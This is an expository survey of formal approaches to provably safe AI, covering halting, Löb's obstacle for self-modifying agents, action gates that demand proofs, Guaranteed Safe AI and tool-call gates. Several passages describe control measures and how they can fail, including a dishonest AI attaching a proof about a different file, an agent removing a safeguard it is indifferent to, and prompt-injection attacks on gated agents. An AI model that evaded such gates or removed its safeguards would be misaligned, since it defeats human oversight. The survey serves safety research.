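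An agent can lose this guarantee by running the network in a loop. A language model produces text piece by piece until it produces an end marker, but nothing in the network ensures that it ever will. Developers therefore stop the model after a fixed number of pieces. An agent that calls the model repeatedly adds another loop, which needs its own limit. Also, if the judge examines only one output at a time, it may approve deleting each of two copies of a contract, even though deleting both is unacceptable.

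Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the whole agent into a final state after a set number of steps. They also suggest subtracting from the agent's reward a penalty that grows until continuing is never worthwhile. The counter is the better basis for a proof because it works regardless of the agent's goals. The penalty gives the agent a reason to stop, but proving that the agent will stop also requires proving that it maximises its reward.

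The claim that guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable is true if the number of possible inputs is finite, as it is for a network with inputs of fixed size, but not in general. In an example adapted from Pérez-Acle's paper, a script runs on an archive with *n* files. It simulates a program *T* on an input *I* for *n* steps and deletes a protected file if *T* has stopped by then. The script finishes on every archive, but it is safe for archives of every size only if *T* never stops on *I*, which no checker can decide for every *T* and *I*. A limit on the size of the archive would make the question decidable again.

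Melo and colleagues state that halting alone does not make an AI aligned, and that someone could use the same method to build a provably misaligned one. They consider defining the judge function the main practical difficulty.

### Whether safe policies are too rare to find

Yao (2025) argues in *The Alignment Trap* that safe policies are so rare that training will never find one, and that checking a policy would be intractable anyway. A policy here is the function from inputs to outputs that a neural network computes. Each setting of the network's weights is a point in a space with one dimension per weight.

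Yao claims that the policies which remain safe under small disturbances have measure zero in this space. This means they take up no volume, just as a line takes up no area in a plane, so a policy drawn at random from an ordinary continuous distribution has zero probability of being one of them.

Designers do not draw policies at random, however, so they may be able to choose a safe one even if safe policies have measure zero, just as anyone can choose a whole number although whole numbers have measure zero among the real numbers. The architecture also determines how much of the space is safe. If the company adds a fixed routine after the network to block any deletion that lacks a logged copy, every setting of the weights produces a system that obeys this rule, even though the network itself is unchanged.

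Most networks get their weights from training, and Yao argues that a typical training path also misses the safe set. The proof assumes that this set has at least two dimensions fewer than the space (the gap can be slightly smaller if the set's dimension is fractional) and that training paths avoid such thin sets. But the path that training follows depends on the target. Consider minimising *x*² + *y*² in a plane. The only solution is the origin, a point, which has two dimensions fewer than the plane. The gradient at (*x*, *y*) is (2*x*, 2*y*), so subtracting half the gradient from any starting point reaches the origin in one step. This example shows that a thin target can be easy to reach, but not that real training finds safe policies, since nobody has so simple a formula for safety.

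Yao's proof that the safe set has measure zero also fails under its own assumptions. Yao defines a safety margin for each policy, calls a policy safe if its margin is at least ε, and states that the margin changes continuously with the weights. Suppose ε is 0.1 and a policy has a margin of 0.5. By continuity, every policy with sufficiently similar weights also has a margin above 0.1. These policies fill a small ball around the first one, so the safe set has positive volume. An arbitrarily small change can push a safe policy's margin below ε only if the margin is exactly ε, but Yao argues that such a change always exists.

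In the same paper, Yao sampled 50,000 random linear policies and found that 186 of them (0.372 per cent) had a hazard probability below the chosen threshold of 0.01. He presents this as support for the theorem, but it points the other way, because a random sample would almost certainly contain no policies from a set of measure zero. The result does not refute the theorem, since a hazard below 1 per cent is a weaker standard than the theorem's robust safety. At this rate, someone drawing policies at random would need only about 270 attempts on average to find one below the threshold.

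Yao also calculates how rare perfectly safe policies are among all the functions a system could compute. Four yes-or-no inputs give 16 possible cases, and there are 65,536 functions that assign "delete" or "keep" to each case. If only one of these functions is safe, the fraction is 1 in 65,536, and it shrinks extremely fast as inputs are added. But safety rarely depends on every answer. If 4 of the 16 cases might involve a signed contract and the AI must answer "keep" in those, it can answer freely in the other 12, so 4,096 functions are safe, or 1 in 16.

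The claim about checking has a sounder basis. Any logical formula with *m* yes-or-no variables defines a policy that acts safely on inputs that make the formula true and unsafely on all others. This policy is safe on all 2^*m* inputs exactly when the formula is always true, and deciding whether a formula is always true is coNP-complete. A counterexample is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that quickly rules out counterexamples for every always-true formula, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

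Unlike the halting problem, this result applies to finite systems, but it too concerns a checker that must handle every policy. A designer can choose a policy whose safety has a short proof, just as the formula "*A* or not *A*" has a one-line proof however hard other formulas are to prove.

Yao defends the focus on the worst case by arguing that a capable AI with misaligned goals searches for the rare inputs on which its safeguards fail. This is a good reason to distrust average-case results, like those for random programs, but also to want a proof, because a proof about all inputs covers the ones such an AI would look for. Yao lists systems that are safe by construction among the possible ways forward.

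## Agents that must prove their successors safe

A proof about a program covers only the code it was written for. If the archive AI replaces its deletion routine, a theorem about the old routine remains true but no longer describes the code that runs. Designers who let an AI rewrite itself or build other systems therefore need a theorem that also covers those successors, which is why Yudkowsky's internal guarantee has a clause about them.

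Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that an agent can also improve by making tools or by learning. They note that when an agent is part of the world it reasons about, its future self is just another part of the environment. The agent then needs a reason to trust that future self, which is hardest to find when the successor is more intelligent than the agent that builds it.

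### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical machine that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The machine starts with an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher. Its axioms describe the hardware, the machine's initial program, what is known about the environment, and a utility function *u*, such as the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.

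The proof searcher builds proofs with a few instructions, such as "add an axiom" and "apply a rule of inference", so it can't write down an invalid proof. It also writes candidate programs that would carry out a rewrite. It looks for a proof of a statement of this form:

*u*(run the candidate at time *t*) > *u*(do not run it at time *t*).

When the machine finds one, it runs the candidate at time *t*. The function *u* accounts for the resources computation uses, so the machine won't spend a year on a rewrite that saves a minute.

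Schmidhuber proves that such a rewrite is globally optimal in the sense that running this candidate now is worth more than waiting for another. The right-hand side of the inequality already includes the value of continuing the proof search, which may find a better candidate later. The left-hand side includes the value of everything the new program will do, including its own later rewrites.

Some of these proofs can be short. For example, if the machine could double the speed of one of its subroutines in a negligible fraction of its lifetime, it may be able to prove that the change is worthwhile without calculating *u*.

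But the machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove useful, whether because its axioms are too weak or because it lacks the time and memory. Schmidhuber replies that humans can't do much without a proof either, but people often adopt improvements because they worked in trials. The Gödel machine can also use observations, but only if its axioms let it derive a theorem about *u* from them.

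Like the internal guarantee, the optimality theorem holds even if the machine is wrong about its environment or *u* is a bad goal. It covers only rewrites for which the machine has found a proof, and it does not show that the machine can find such a proof when the new version will itself act on proofs.

### Löb's theorem

Write *T* ⊢ φ for "the theory *T* proves φ", and □φ for the arithmetical statement that *T* has a proof of φ. Martin Löb proved in 1955 that, for any theory *T* with a computable set of axioms and enough arithmetic:

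If *T* ⊢ □φ → φ, then *T* ⊢ φ.

So *T* can prove "if *T* proves φ, then φ is true" only when *T* proves φ anyway. The derivation uses three facts about provability:

- If *T* ⊢ φ, then *T* ⊢ □φ.
- *T* ⊢ □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ).
- *T* ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

It also uses Gödel's method of self-reference, which gives a sentence ψ such that *T* ⊢ ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). Suppose that *T* ⊢ □φ → φ.

1. *T* ⊢ □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), by the first two facts and the definition of ψ.
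2. *T* ⊢ □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), by the second fact.
3. *T* ⊢ □ψ → □φ, because □ψ implies □□ψ by the third fact.
4. *T* ⊢ □ψ → φ, by the supposition.
5. *T* ⊢ ψ, because line 4 is equivalent to ψ.
6. *T* ⊢ □ψ, by the first fact.
7. *T* ⊢ φ, from lines 4 and 6.

If φ is the statement 0 = 1, then □φ → φ means that *T* is consistent. If *T* proved its own consistency, it would also prove 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

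The same problem arises outside arithmetic, in logics of knowledge and belief. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the standard ones become inconsistent once they contain self-referential sentences. The three facts above also hold in these logics, with "the agent knows" or "the agent believes" in place of "*T* proves". The logics add that whatever an agent knows is true, or that an agent never believes a contradiction, and by Löb's theorem either addition makes them inconsistent. Most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy rest on such a logic, according to the paper, which proposes two replacements.

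### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied the theorem to self-modifying AI in a 2013 draft, which Yudkowsky presented in the post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. A tiling agent approves building agents very similar to itself, including in their goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

Suppose the archive AI performs an action *b* only if *T* ⊢ Safe(*b*), where Safe(*b*) means that *b* never causes a signed contract to lose its last copy. The AI wants to hand over to a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same theory. A handover is also an action, so the AI needs a proof in *T* that it is safe. It could try to reason as follows:

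1. The successor's code shows that it performs *b* only if *T* proves Safe(*b*). So *T* ⊢ Does(*b*) → □Safe(*b*).
2. The handover is safe if everything the successor does is safe. So the AI needs *T* ⊢ Does(*b*) → Safe(*b*) for every *b*.
3. To get from line 1 to line 2 without knowing what the successor will do, it needs *T* ⊢ □Safe(*b*) → Safe(*b*) for every *b*.
4. By Löb's theorem, *T* then proves Safe(*b*) for every *b*.
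5. One possible *b* deletes the only copy of a signed lease, and *T* also proves that this is unsafe. So *T* is inconsistent and proves everything.

If *T* is consistent, the AI therefore cannot approve the successor in this way, even though the successor is exactly as careful as the AI. The difficulty arises even before the code changes. Weaver (2013) observes in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* that the agent cannot affirm that its present reasoning is sound.

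The obstacle does not rule out every successor. If the AI can calculate everything the successor will do, it can prove each of those actions safe directly. Schmidhuber's criterion, which only compares a rewrite with the existing code, could also permit a new version that provably does the same things sooner. But a more intelligent successor is useful mainly because it will find actions its predecessor did not think of. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore require an account of trust to work even when the AI can't predict its successor's choices. They call this the Vingean principle.

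### A chain of weaker theories

The AI can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Safe(*b*) is a claim that something never happens, and a consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic proves such claims only when they are true. The AI can therefore trust the successor's proofs of such claims if it knows that the successor's theory is consistent.

Let *T*₀ be some basic theory, and let each *T*ₖ₊₁ be *T*ₖ with the added axiom that *T*ₖ is consistent. An AI that uses *T*₃ can approve a successor that uses *T*₂, which can approve one that uses *T*₁, which can approve one that uses *T*₀. The AI that uses *T*₀ cannot approve another successor of this kind.

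Each generation can also prove fewer actions safe. Suppose a script searches for a contradiction in *T*₂ and deletes a protected file if it finds one. An AI that uses *T*₃ can prove the script harmless, but its successor, which uses *T*₂, can't and has to refuse to run it. The script has no practical use, so the loss at each handover may not matter in practice. The end of the chain matters more, because the last AI can't hand over to any successor whose actions it can't predict.

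Designers can allow more handovers by starting with a larger *n*. Yudkowsky had a billion modifications in mind, and the description of *T*ₙ for *n* = 1,000,000,000 is hardly longer than that of *T*₃, because the number takes only 30 bits. A theory that combines all the *T*ₙ even lets the first AI choose *n* when it hands over, but the number of remaining handovers is fixed from then on.

### Theories that do not run out

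Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft contains two constructions that avoid this decline. In both, as Weaver describes them, every agent in an infinite sequence can prove that it is justified in activating the next, and no agent's deductive power falls below a level chosen at the start.

One of them is known as Marcello's waterfall, after Marcello Herreshoff. For prohibitions, it can work as follows. The theory *W*ₙ consists of basic arithmetic and one further axiom: if *n* does not encode a proof of a contradiction in standard set theory, then *W*ₙ₊₁ is consistent. For any particular *n*, a finite calculation confirms the condition. So *W*ₙ proves that *W*ₙ₊₁ is consistent, and an AI that uses *W*ₙ can approve a successor that uses *W*ₙ₊₁. The chain of successors can continue forever, and every *W*ₙ is consistent if set theory is.

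The construction fails for goals that require something to happen eventually. Suppose the task is to press a button at some point, and each theory also contains the axiom that the next theory's proofs of "somebody will press the button" are correct. Each AI can then prove that its successors will press it, so each may leave the job to the next one, and nobody ever presses it. In this situation, known as the procrastination paradox, the theories are consistent but prove the false statement that somebody will press the button.

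In the other construction, called parametric polymorphism, every generation uses the same theory. The theory contains an unspecified whole number κ and axioms stating that, if κ is greater than 0, whatever the theory proves about κ is true of κ − 1. Under this construction, the archive AI acts only if it can prove that no contract will be lost during the next κ steps. A successor with the same rule will also have proofs about κ steps, but its predecessor can conclude from them only that κ − 1 steps are safe. The handover itself takes one more step, which the predecessor can check directly, so the total is again κ.

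The axioms don't lead to a contradiction. They hold trivially when κ is 0, so everything the theory proves is true of 0. It follows that they hold when κ is 1, then when κ is 2, and so on. People can conclude from this argument that a contract will never be lost, because whatever the AI proves about κ is true of every whole number. The AI cannot draw that conclusion within its own theory, where it can prove only a statement about κ.

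Positive goals are again harder. Freeing a gigabyte takes at least one step, so the AI has to assume that κ exceeds some minimum, which rises by one with each handover.

### Probabilities instead of proofs

An AI that acts in the real world will mostly have to rely on probabilities, and the 2013 draft left the problem open for agents that do. A probability can fall when the AI learns something new, whereas a proof stays valid when axioms are added. For example, an AI may be almost certain that a folder contains only duplicates until it reads the folder's label. An AI that approved a successor because the successor's plans were probably safe may therefore have to withdraw that approval.

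Löb's theorem, however, does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning, as Stuart Armstrong pointed out in April 2013 (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, *Understanding Trust*, 2025). That year, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz described how an agent could assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. In their scheme, if the agent's probability for a statement φ lies strictly between *a* and *b*, the agent is certain that it does.

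Under this scheme, the agent's knowledge of itself is always slightly inexact, as a self-referential sentence shows. Let λ be the sentence "the agent's probability for λ is below 0.5". If the probability were below 0.5, the agent would be certain of that, and therefore of λ, so the probability would be 1. If it were above 0.5, the agent would be certain that λ is false, so the probability would be 0. The probability must therefore be exactly 0.5. The agent knows that the value lies in any interval around 0.5, however small, but doesn't know whether it is below 0.5. Demski and colleagues add that no real computer could carry out the scheme.

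Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, can run on a computer in principle. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted, and improves them so that no simple betting strategy can exploit them indefinitely. It can also handle many questions about its own beliefs. But Demski and colleagues explain that it isn't enough to prove a theorem about successors. Its early beliefs can be almost arbitrary, which is a problem for an agent that judges actions by its original beliefs. It also assigns probabilities to only finitely many statements at any moment, and a statement listing them all is too long to be included.

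*Understanding Trust* gives positive results under stronger assumptions. In the paper, an agent trusts a later version of itself if it does not prefer to modify that version. The theorems are about updateless decision theory, in which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before observing anything.

In the simplest theorem, the agent chooses its responses to all possible observations in one calculation. If results depend only on outward behaviour, then for every set of responses that includes self-modification, another set produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because an agent that chooses all its responses at once never has to trust a successor it can't predict.

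A more relevant theorem covers an agent that makes one choice at a time. The agent knows the rule it will use to make later choices, but not what it will choose. To reach the same conclusion, the theorem assumes that each self-modification changes the response to a single observation and triggers no further modifications. It also assumes that the agent values its later choice at least as highly as it would if it already knew what that choice would be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is.

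They call the limits on self-modification obviously severe and their results sketches. Even with all the assumptions, the theorem rules out only a strict preference for modification. An agent indifferent between keeping a safeguard and removing it might still remove it. An undated sequel, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes the assumption about later choices. If the agent's estimate is wrong by at most ε, self-modification can look better than the alternatives by at most ε. The error doesn't grow during the derivation, but the agent may still prefer a modification that seems slightly better. The sequel states that tiling isn't guaranteed.

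### Does the obstacle matter for AI that does not reason by proof?

Yudkowsky wrote in the 2013 post that the draft was "very far off from how a realistic AI would work", but he defended it with an analogy to chess. He argued that a description of perfect play with unlimited computing power is far from a working chess program, but someone who can't give even that description is confused about the game and has no hope of writing the program. He admitted he could not be certain the analogy holds for self-modifying AI.

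A commenter on the post argued that there are so many possible models of AI that work on any one of them is very unlikely to be relevant. One could just as well model a self-improving AI as the Chinese economy, or as a chess program that adjusts how it evaluates positions based on which settings win more games. The commenter thought that spreading rationality and concern for global welfare would reduce the risk from AI more cheaply.

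Yudkowsky replied that he would also welcome a paper on how one economy could build another while preserving the prices of intrinsic goods. Any formal model gives people something definite to criticise. With the draft's model, for instance, people could state exactly why its method fails for agents that use probabilities. This is a good defence of the draft as a first step, but it doesn't address the commenter's point about how likely the work is to be relevant.

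Others in the discussion observed that humans and calculators don't run into the obstacle. It comes from Löb's theorem and affects only agents whose own rules require a proof before they act. A neural network that helps to train its replacement has no such rule, so it can go ahead, but then nobody has a proof that the replacement is safe. The obstacle therefore matters to the extent that people want an AI to prove its successor safe before handing over to it.

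### Keeping part of the system fixed

People can sometimes certify a whole chain of successors from outside. Suppose every AI in the chain obeys one rule: take an ordinary action only with a proof in *T* that it is safe, and hand over control only to a system that obeys this same rule. People who accept that *T* is consistent can then conclude that no ordinary action in any generation is unsafe. No AI in the chain has to prove this, because the rule permits the handover without it. But every successor must keep the rule, including the theory *T*, so none can adopt better axioms or act on good evidence that falls short of proof.

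Goertzel's GOLEM (Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-architecture) also keeps an outer part fixed, but it relies on prediction. A fixed program searches for new control programs, estimates how well each would serve a fixed goal, and installs one that scores better than the current program. Since the outer program never replaces itself, it has no successor that must be shown to be trustworthy. This supports Goertzel's suggestion that goal preservation might be provable for such a design. But any flaw in the fixed parts remains. The estimates can also be wrong, so replacing the control program carries the same small risk at each rewrite that worried Yudkowsky.

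Weaver suggests letting the new agent think but not act. The original agent then only has to judge whether a particular action is justified, and never has to give another agent general permission to act. Weaver offers a solution to the problem of judging particular actions. He notes that for an AI that rewrites itself, this approach could mean restricting which parts of its code it may change.

### The claim that only unchanging systems can stay certified

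In the June 2026 preprint on the unverifiability of AGI alignment, Gumbau Mezquita claims that no algorithm can determine whether a certified safety property will survive a system's next self-modification. He concludes that only systems whose behaviour has stopped changing can have lasting certification, and that such systems are no longer general.

He represents self-modification as a computable function Φ that takes any program and returns its next version. The theorem assumes that if two programs behave identically, their next versions do too. It also assumes that Φ is disruptive, meaning that at least one safe program has an unsafe next version, and that a program that never produces output is unsafe, as is its next version. Under these assumptions, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program and its next version are either both safe or both unsafe. The proof applies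 Rice's theorem to this property.

The theorem is correct, but the conclusion about certified systems doesn't follow. In the preprint's example, a program counts as safe if it gives an output for every input, and Φ turns any program into one that gives no output for any input except possibly 0. The next version is therefore never safe, and anyone who knows that the current program is safe can correctly predict that the next version won't be. In this example, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program is safe in the first place.

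Safety can also last while behaviour changes. Suppose the programs output numbers and Φ adds 1 to every output. If the first version gives an output for every input, so does every later version, although no two versions behave alike. This Φ is not disruptive, so it is not a counterexample to the theorem, but it refutes the broader claim that lasting safety requires unchanging behaviour. The archive program that deletes only files with a logged copy is a more practical example, since its proof still applies however often the company replaces the predictor inside it.

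The theorem therefore does not apply when the permitted modifications are restricted. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges this for a small, fixed set of modifications, which rules out some self-improvement. But the set need not be small. Suppose a sound checker lets the system install a new version only with a certificate that it is safe, and otherwise leaves the system unchanged. A safe program then never has an unsafe next version, so this Φ is not disruptive. It also violates the assumption about identical behaviour, because two programs that behave alike can differ in how easy they are to prove safe, depending on how their code is written.

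His arguments against supervision and practical checks have similar limits. He argues that one AGI cannot reliably supervise another, because the supervisor's own correctness would need a further supervisor, and so on without end. But he assumes that every supervisor modifies itself disruptively, whereas a proof checker can be small and never change. He also shows that any check that tests a system on finitely many inputs can approve one that misbehaves on all the others. A checker that reads the code and a proof does not have this limitation.

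Such a checker still rejects some safe modifications, as every sound checker does. If it accepts only proofs in *T*, Löb's theorem implies that it rejects one developers might want, a more capable successor that also acts on whatever *T* proves safe.

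## Proving each action safe instead of the agent

Löb's theorem is an obstacle when an AI must prove that a successor's reasoning is trustworthy. Designers can avoid it by requiring a safety certificate for each action instead of trying to prove anything about the agent. An action gate, a checker between the agent and the world, blocks any action that lacks its own certificate. The agent can then be opaque and even rewrite itself, as long as it can't bypass or change the gate.

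### From a proposal to an action

Suppose the archive AI wants to delete file 812, a large recording. The gate handles the request as follows:

1. **Proposal.** The AI names the exact action, "delete file 812".
2. **World model.** The gate supplies axioms about the archive: which files it holds now, what the delete instruction does, and which other programs can remove files.
3. **Specification.** The gate supplies the statement that must stay true, that every signed contract has an intact copy.
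4. **Proof search.** The AI, or another untrusted program, looks for a proof that the action keeps the specification true. Here the proof is short: file 977 contains the same bytes, the instruction removes only the file it names, and nothing else can remove file 977.
5. **Check.** A small trusted program verifies the proof.
6. **Execution.** If the proof is correct, the gate deletes file 812.
7. **Default.** If no correct proof arrives within the time limit, the gate carries out a default action instead, which here is to keep the file.

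The gate must check that the proof is about the requested action, as well as that its reasoning is valid. Otherwise a dishonest AI could request the deletion of file 812 and attach a valid proof about file 813. The archive also must not change between the check and the deletion. If another program deletes file 977 in that time, the proof no longer matches the archive, so the gate should lock both files until it has finished.

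### A default that is safe wherever it may be needed

Doing nothing is a safe default only from some states. Suppose the archive's operating system empties a temporary folder every midnight. The AI moves the only copy of a lease into this folder, planning to move it to a new disk later. The first move destroys nothing, so the AI can prove that every contract still has an intact copy afterwards. When it proposes the second move, the prover runs out of time, so the gate does nothing. At midnight the operating system deletes the lease, even though every action the gate allowed had a valid certificate.

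The company can prevent this by making the certificates prove more. Let *V* be a set of states with these properties:

- In every state in *V*, every signed contract has an intact copy.
- If the gate carries out the default in a state in *V*, every state that can follow, according to the world model, is also in *V*.

The gate now allows an action only if it comes with a proof that every possible next state is in *V*. If the archive starts in *V*, then by induction it stays there, because a certified action leads to *V* by its proof and the default leads to *V* by the second property. Within the world model, then, no contract is ever lost, even if the AI never finds another proof.

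*V* excludes any state in which the only copy of a lease is in the temporary folder, so the gate blocks the AI's first move. The company could choose a more active default, such as moving everything out of the temporary folder and then waiting. If it can prove that this default always empties the folder before midnight, *V* becomes larger and the gate can permit the first move.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car. Nobody can safely switch off its controller while it is moving, so it needs a trustworthy backup that can bring it to a safe state. The paper would give the backup a smaller specification and a world model with weaker assumptions. This makes sense because the backup takes over when the main system's assumptions may have failed. For such a car, *V* might contain only the states in which it can still stop within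 the stretch of road that its sensors show to be clear. The gate would then block any acceleration that would make the car too fast to stop within that stretch, even if the road beyond turned out to be empty.

### Hardware that demands a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro propose gates of this kind for physical machines. Their "provable contracts" are secure hardware that checks an action against a formal specification before the action happens. Even an inscrutable or misaligned AI could then recommend actions. People would keep control of the specifications, with AI helping to make them complete. An AI could write code and proofs, but not the proof checker.

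In one of their examples, a terrorist group uses AI to design a virus, has a laboratory make it, and spreads it with drones. They want several independent barriers: design software that releases only provably safe molecules, DNA synthesis machines that require a safety proof for each job, and drones that don't fly without one. The hardware would also erase its cryptographic keys if it detected tampering.

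The plan relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. A checker for MetaMath, a language for formal mathematics, takes about 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with length. A search for a proof of 40 binary symbols has about 1.1 trillion candidates, but only about 2.1 million if the prover can split the task into two independent proofs of 20 symbols each. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to become good at finding such splits, as human programmers are.

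Their argument that no other path guarantees controllable AGI starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, which is distinct from his incompleteness theorems. Under the completeness theorem, any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Since computers have finitely many states, they infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a powerful AGI may find.

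This inference works for a finite machine that the axioms describe completely, although the proof may be far too long for anyone to find, but it fails for a system that they describe only in part. Suppose the axioms leave open whether an encrypted mailbox contains a signed contract. Nobody can then prove that deleting the mailbox is safe, even if it contains nothing important. Harm is compatible with the axioms, which is a reason for caution, but it may be impossible in the actual archive.

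### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and their co-authors, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, place such proposals in a wider family called Guaranteed Safe AI, in which a world model, a specification and a verifier together provide a quantitative guarantee that a system is safe. The verifier must approve any output before it affects the world. It can check each output at run time, as an action gate does, or prove something about the whole system beforehand.

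The authors grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Component | Lowest grade | A middle grade | Highest grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World model | 0: none, only assumptions implicit in the training | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: none, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: a complete account of what humans might want in every context |
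| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check |

The top grade for world models suits a guarantee about actions, such as "delete a file only if the log shows an identical copy", because the AI can follow that rule in any world. A guarantee about outcomes still needs a world model.

For a strong guarantee, the authors require a verifier of grade 8 or above. At grade 8, the developer knows how much of the space of possibilities a finite run of tests has covered. At grade 9, the verifier gives an upper bound on the probability of failure that is never too low, and a formal proof gives a bound of zero relative to the world model. The authors consider grade 9 sufficient for formal proofs because people need to understand only the simple checker. But a high grade for one component doesn't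 make up for a low grade for another. If the world model is a trained simulator that nobody can interpret (grade 1), even a perfect proof covers only what happens in the simulator.

World models often have to include people, whose behaviour is hard to predict. The paper suggests specifying a set of things that people might do and requiring the guarantee to hold for all of them. In the archive, the model could allow a clerk to upload, rename or edit any file at any time, so the proof wouldn't depend on estimating how likely the clerk is to do any of these. The drawback is that the AI can prove fewer actions safe, because it can no longer certify an action that is safe only if the clerk behaves sensibly.

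Uncertainty about the model also limits the guarantee. If a model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof about *n* steps justifies a confidence of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ that the specification will hold in reality. With ε = 0.001, this is about 90 per cent for 100 steps but only 37 per cent for 1,000. One remedy is to deploy a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe state. Each proof then covers fewer steps, which also makes it easier to find.

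### The British research programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) adopted this approach as a funding area in 2023. Dalrymple, a programme director at the agency, explained why in *Mathematics for Safe AI* (2023). He believed that the world needs new technology to certify powerful AI, that testing will not be reliable enough, and that people will eventually be able to build auditable models of everything human flourishing depends on.

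Dalrymple argued against relying on tests by using an example from the board game Go. Programs considered stronger than AlphaGo, which had beaten a former world champion, lost to Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who had learned that they fail to detect when one of their own ring-shaped groups of stones is about to be captured. Dalrymple also reported that fewer than 0.4 per cent of papers at leading AI conferences mentioned keywords related to mathematical proof or similar methods.

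The document concedes that formally verifying fully general AI may be impossible. Dalrymple proposed using such AI to develop specifications, and then solutions that people can certify. As with an action gate, the proofs would cover what the AI produces instead of the AI itself. The Safeguarded AI funding programme grew out of the document.

In August 2026 ARIA reorganised its research portfolio and moved the area into another, Trust Everything, Everywhere. According to the agency's notice on *Mathematics for Safe AI*, the area's founding beliefs still hold, its full remit continues for future programmes and seed funding, and the change affected no active funding.

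### Which rules a gate can enforce

Developers already put simpler gates in front of language-model agents. These agents act through tool calls, which are requests to run an outside program, such as one that sends an email or deletes a file. The gate in *ActGov* (2026) intercepts each call and lets it run only if it is within the current task's permissions and breaks no security rule. A language model supplies some of the facts the rules refer to, such as whether an address came from the user or from an untrusted email, but it does not decide whether the call runs.

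Some gates also include formal proofs. *NOMOS* (2026) describes VeriGuard, a system that generates code for each policy and revises it until a verifier proves that the code meets its specification. But at each check, a language model translates the agent's data into the form the policy code expects. If the model labels a contract as a memo, the code will apply the wrong rule even though it meets its specification.

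Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, determines which rules a gate of this kind can enforce at all. The gate sees the actions that have taken effect so far and the next proposed call, and must decide before that call runs. It should never let a sequence of actions break the rule, and it should never interfere with a sequence that obeys it. Ray proves that a gate can do both exactly when the following conditions hold:

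- Every violation becomes definite at some finite point, after which nothing can repair it.
- The gate can recognise from the history whether the next action would be such a point.

If the conditions hold, the gate blocks the action that would make the violation definite. If a violation never becomes definite, then at every finite stage the sequence could still turn out to obey the rule. The gate therefore has no right moment to intervene and lets the whole violation through.

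A limit on total payments to each recipient satisfies both conditions, because the gate can keep a running sum. A rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation does not, because the confirmation could always still come later, and blocking the payment would also interfere with an agent that would have confirmed it. The archive company would have the same problem with a rule that every deletion must eventually appear in the audit log. It could instead require the log entry before the deletion, which a gate can enforce.

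Pérez-Acle calls his theorem about certificates for programs the dual of Ray's. A gate can stop a program from deleting protected files even if nobody can certify the program in advance, because the gate only has to check the next step.

Ray's theorem doesn't cover the temporary folder problem. In his model, a blocked call has no effect outside the agent, so blocking never breaks a rule. He sets aside consequences such as delays and retries. The theorem also assumes that the gate gets correct answers to questions such as whether an email contains personal data.

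In Ray's experiments, language models supplied these judgements, and they made mistakes. With a small model as judge, attacks on an agent succeeded in 4 of 949 runs instead of 45, but the gate blocked 78 per cent of calls and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4 to 18.0 per cent. Blocking a call also changes what the agent does next, sometimes for the worse. In a separate comparison of 389 tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate, and 5 succeeded only with it.

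### A bound on the probability of harm

For many useful actions, nobody can prove that harm is impossible, but a gate could instead require a proof that harm is unlikely. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies how to bound the probability of harm when the correct theory of the world is unknown. In this approach, a learning system assigns each of many theories a prior probability, then updates it to a posterior probability as data arrive.

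Here is an invented example with four theories about an archive and one proposed deletion:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of harm if the theory is true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.60 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.90 |

The average probability of harm, weighted by the posterior, is about 3 per cent. A gate that rejects actions with an average risk above 5 per cent would allow this action. But if theory C is true, the real risk is 20 per cent.

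The more cautious method ranks the theories by posterior probability. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. With α = 0.05, it keeps A, B and C but drops D, whose probability is below the required 0.05. The gate then uses the highest risk among the remaining theories, 20 per cent, and rejects the deletion.

Let *P*\* be the prior probability of the true theory, and let δ be the chance of error that the company accepts. If α < δ × *P*\*, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true risk never exceeds the calculated one, at any time and for any action. Data generated by the true theory may lower its posterior for a while, but the chance that the posterior ever falls below δ × *P*\* is at most δ. As long as it doesn't, the posterior stays above α. The probabilities of all the theories add up to at most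 1, so the true theory then meets the condition for being kept, and the highest risk among the kept theories is at least as high as the true one.

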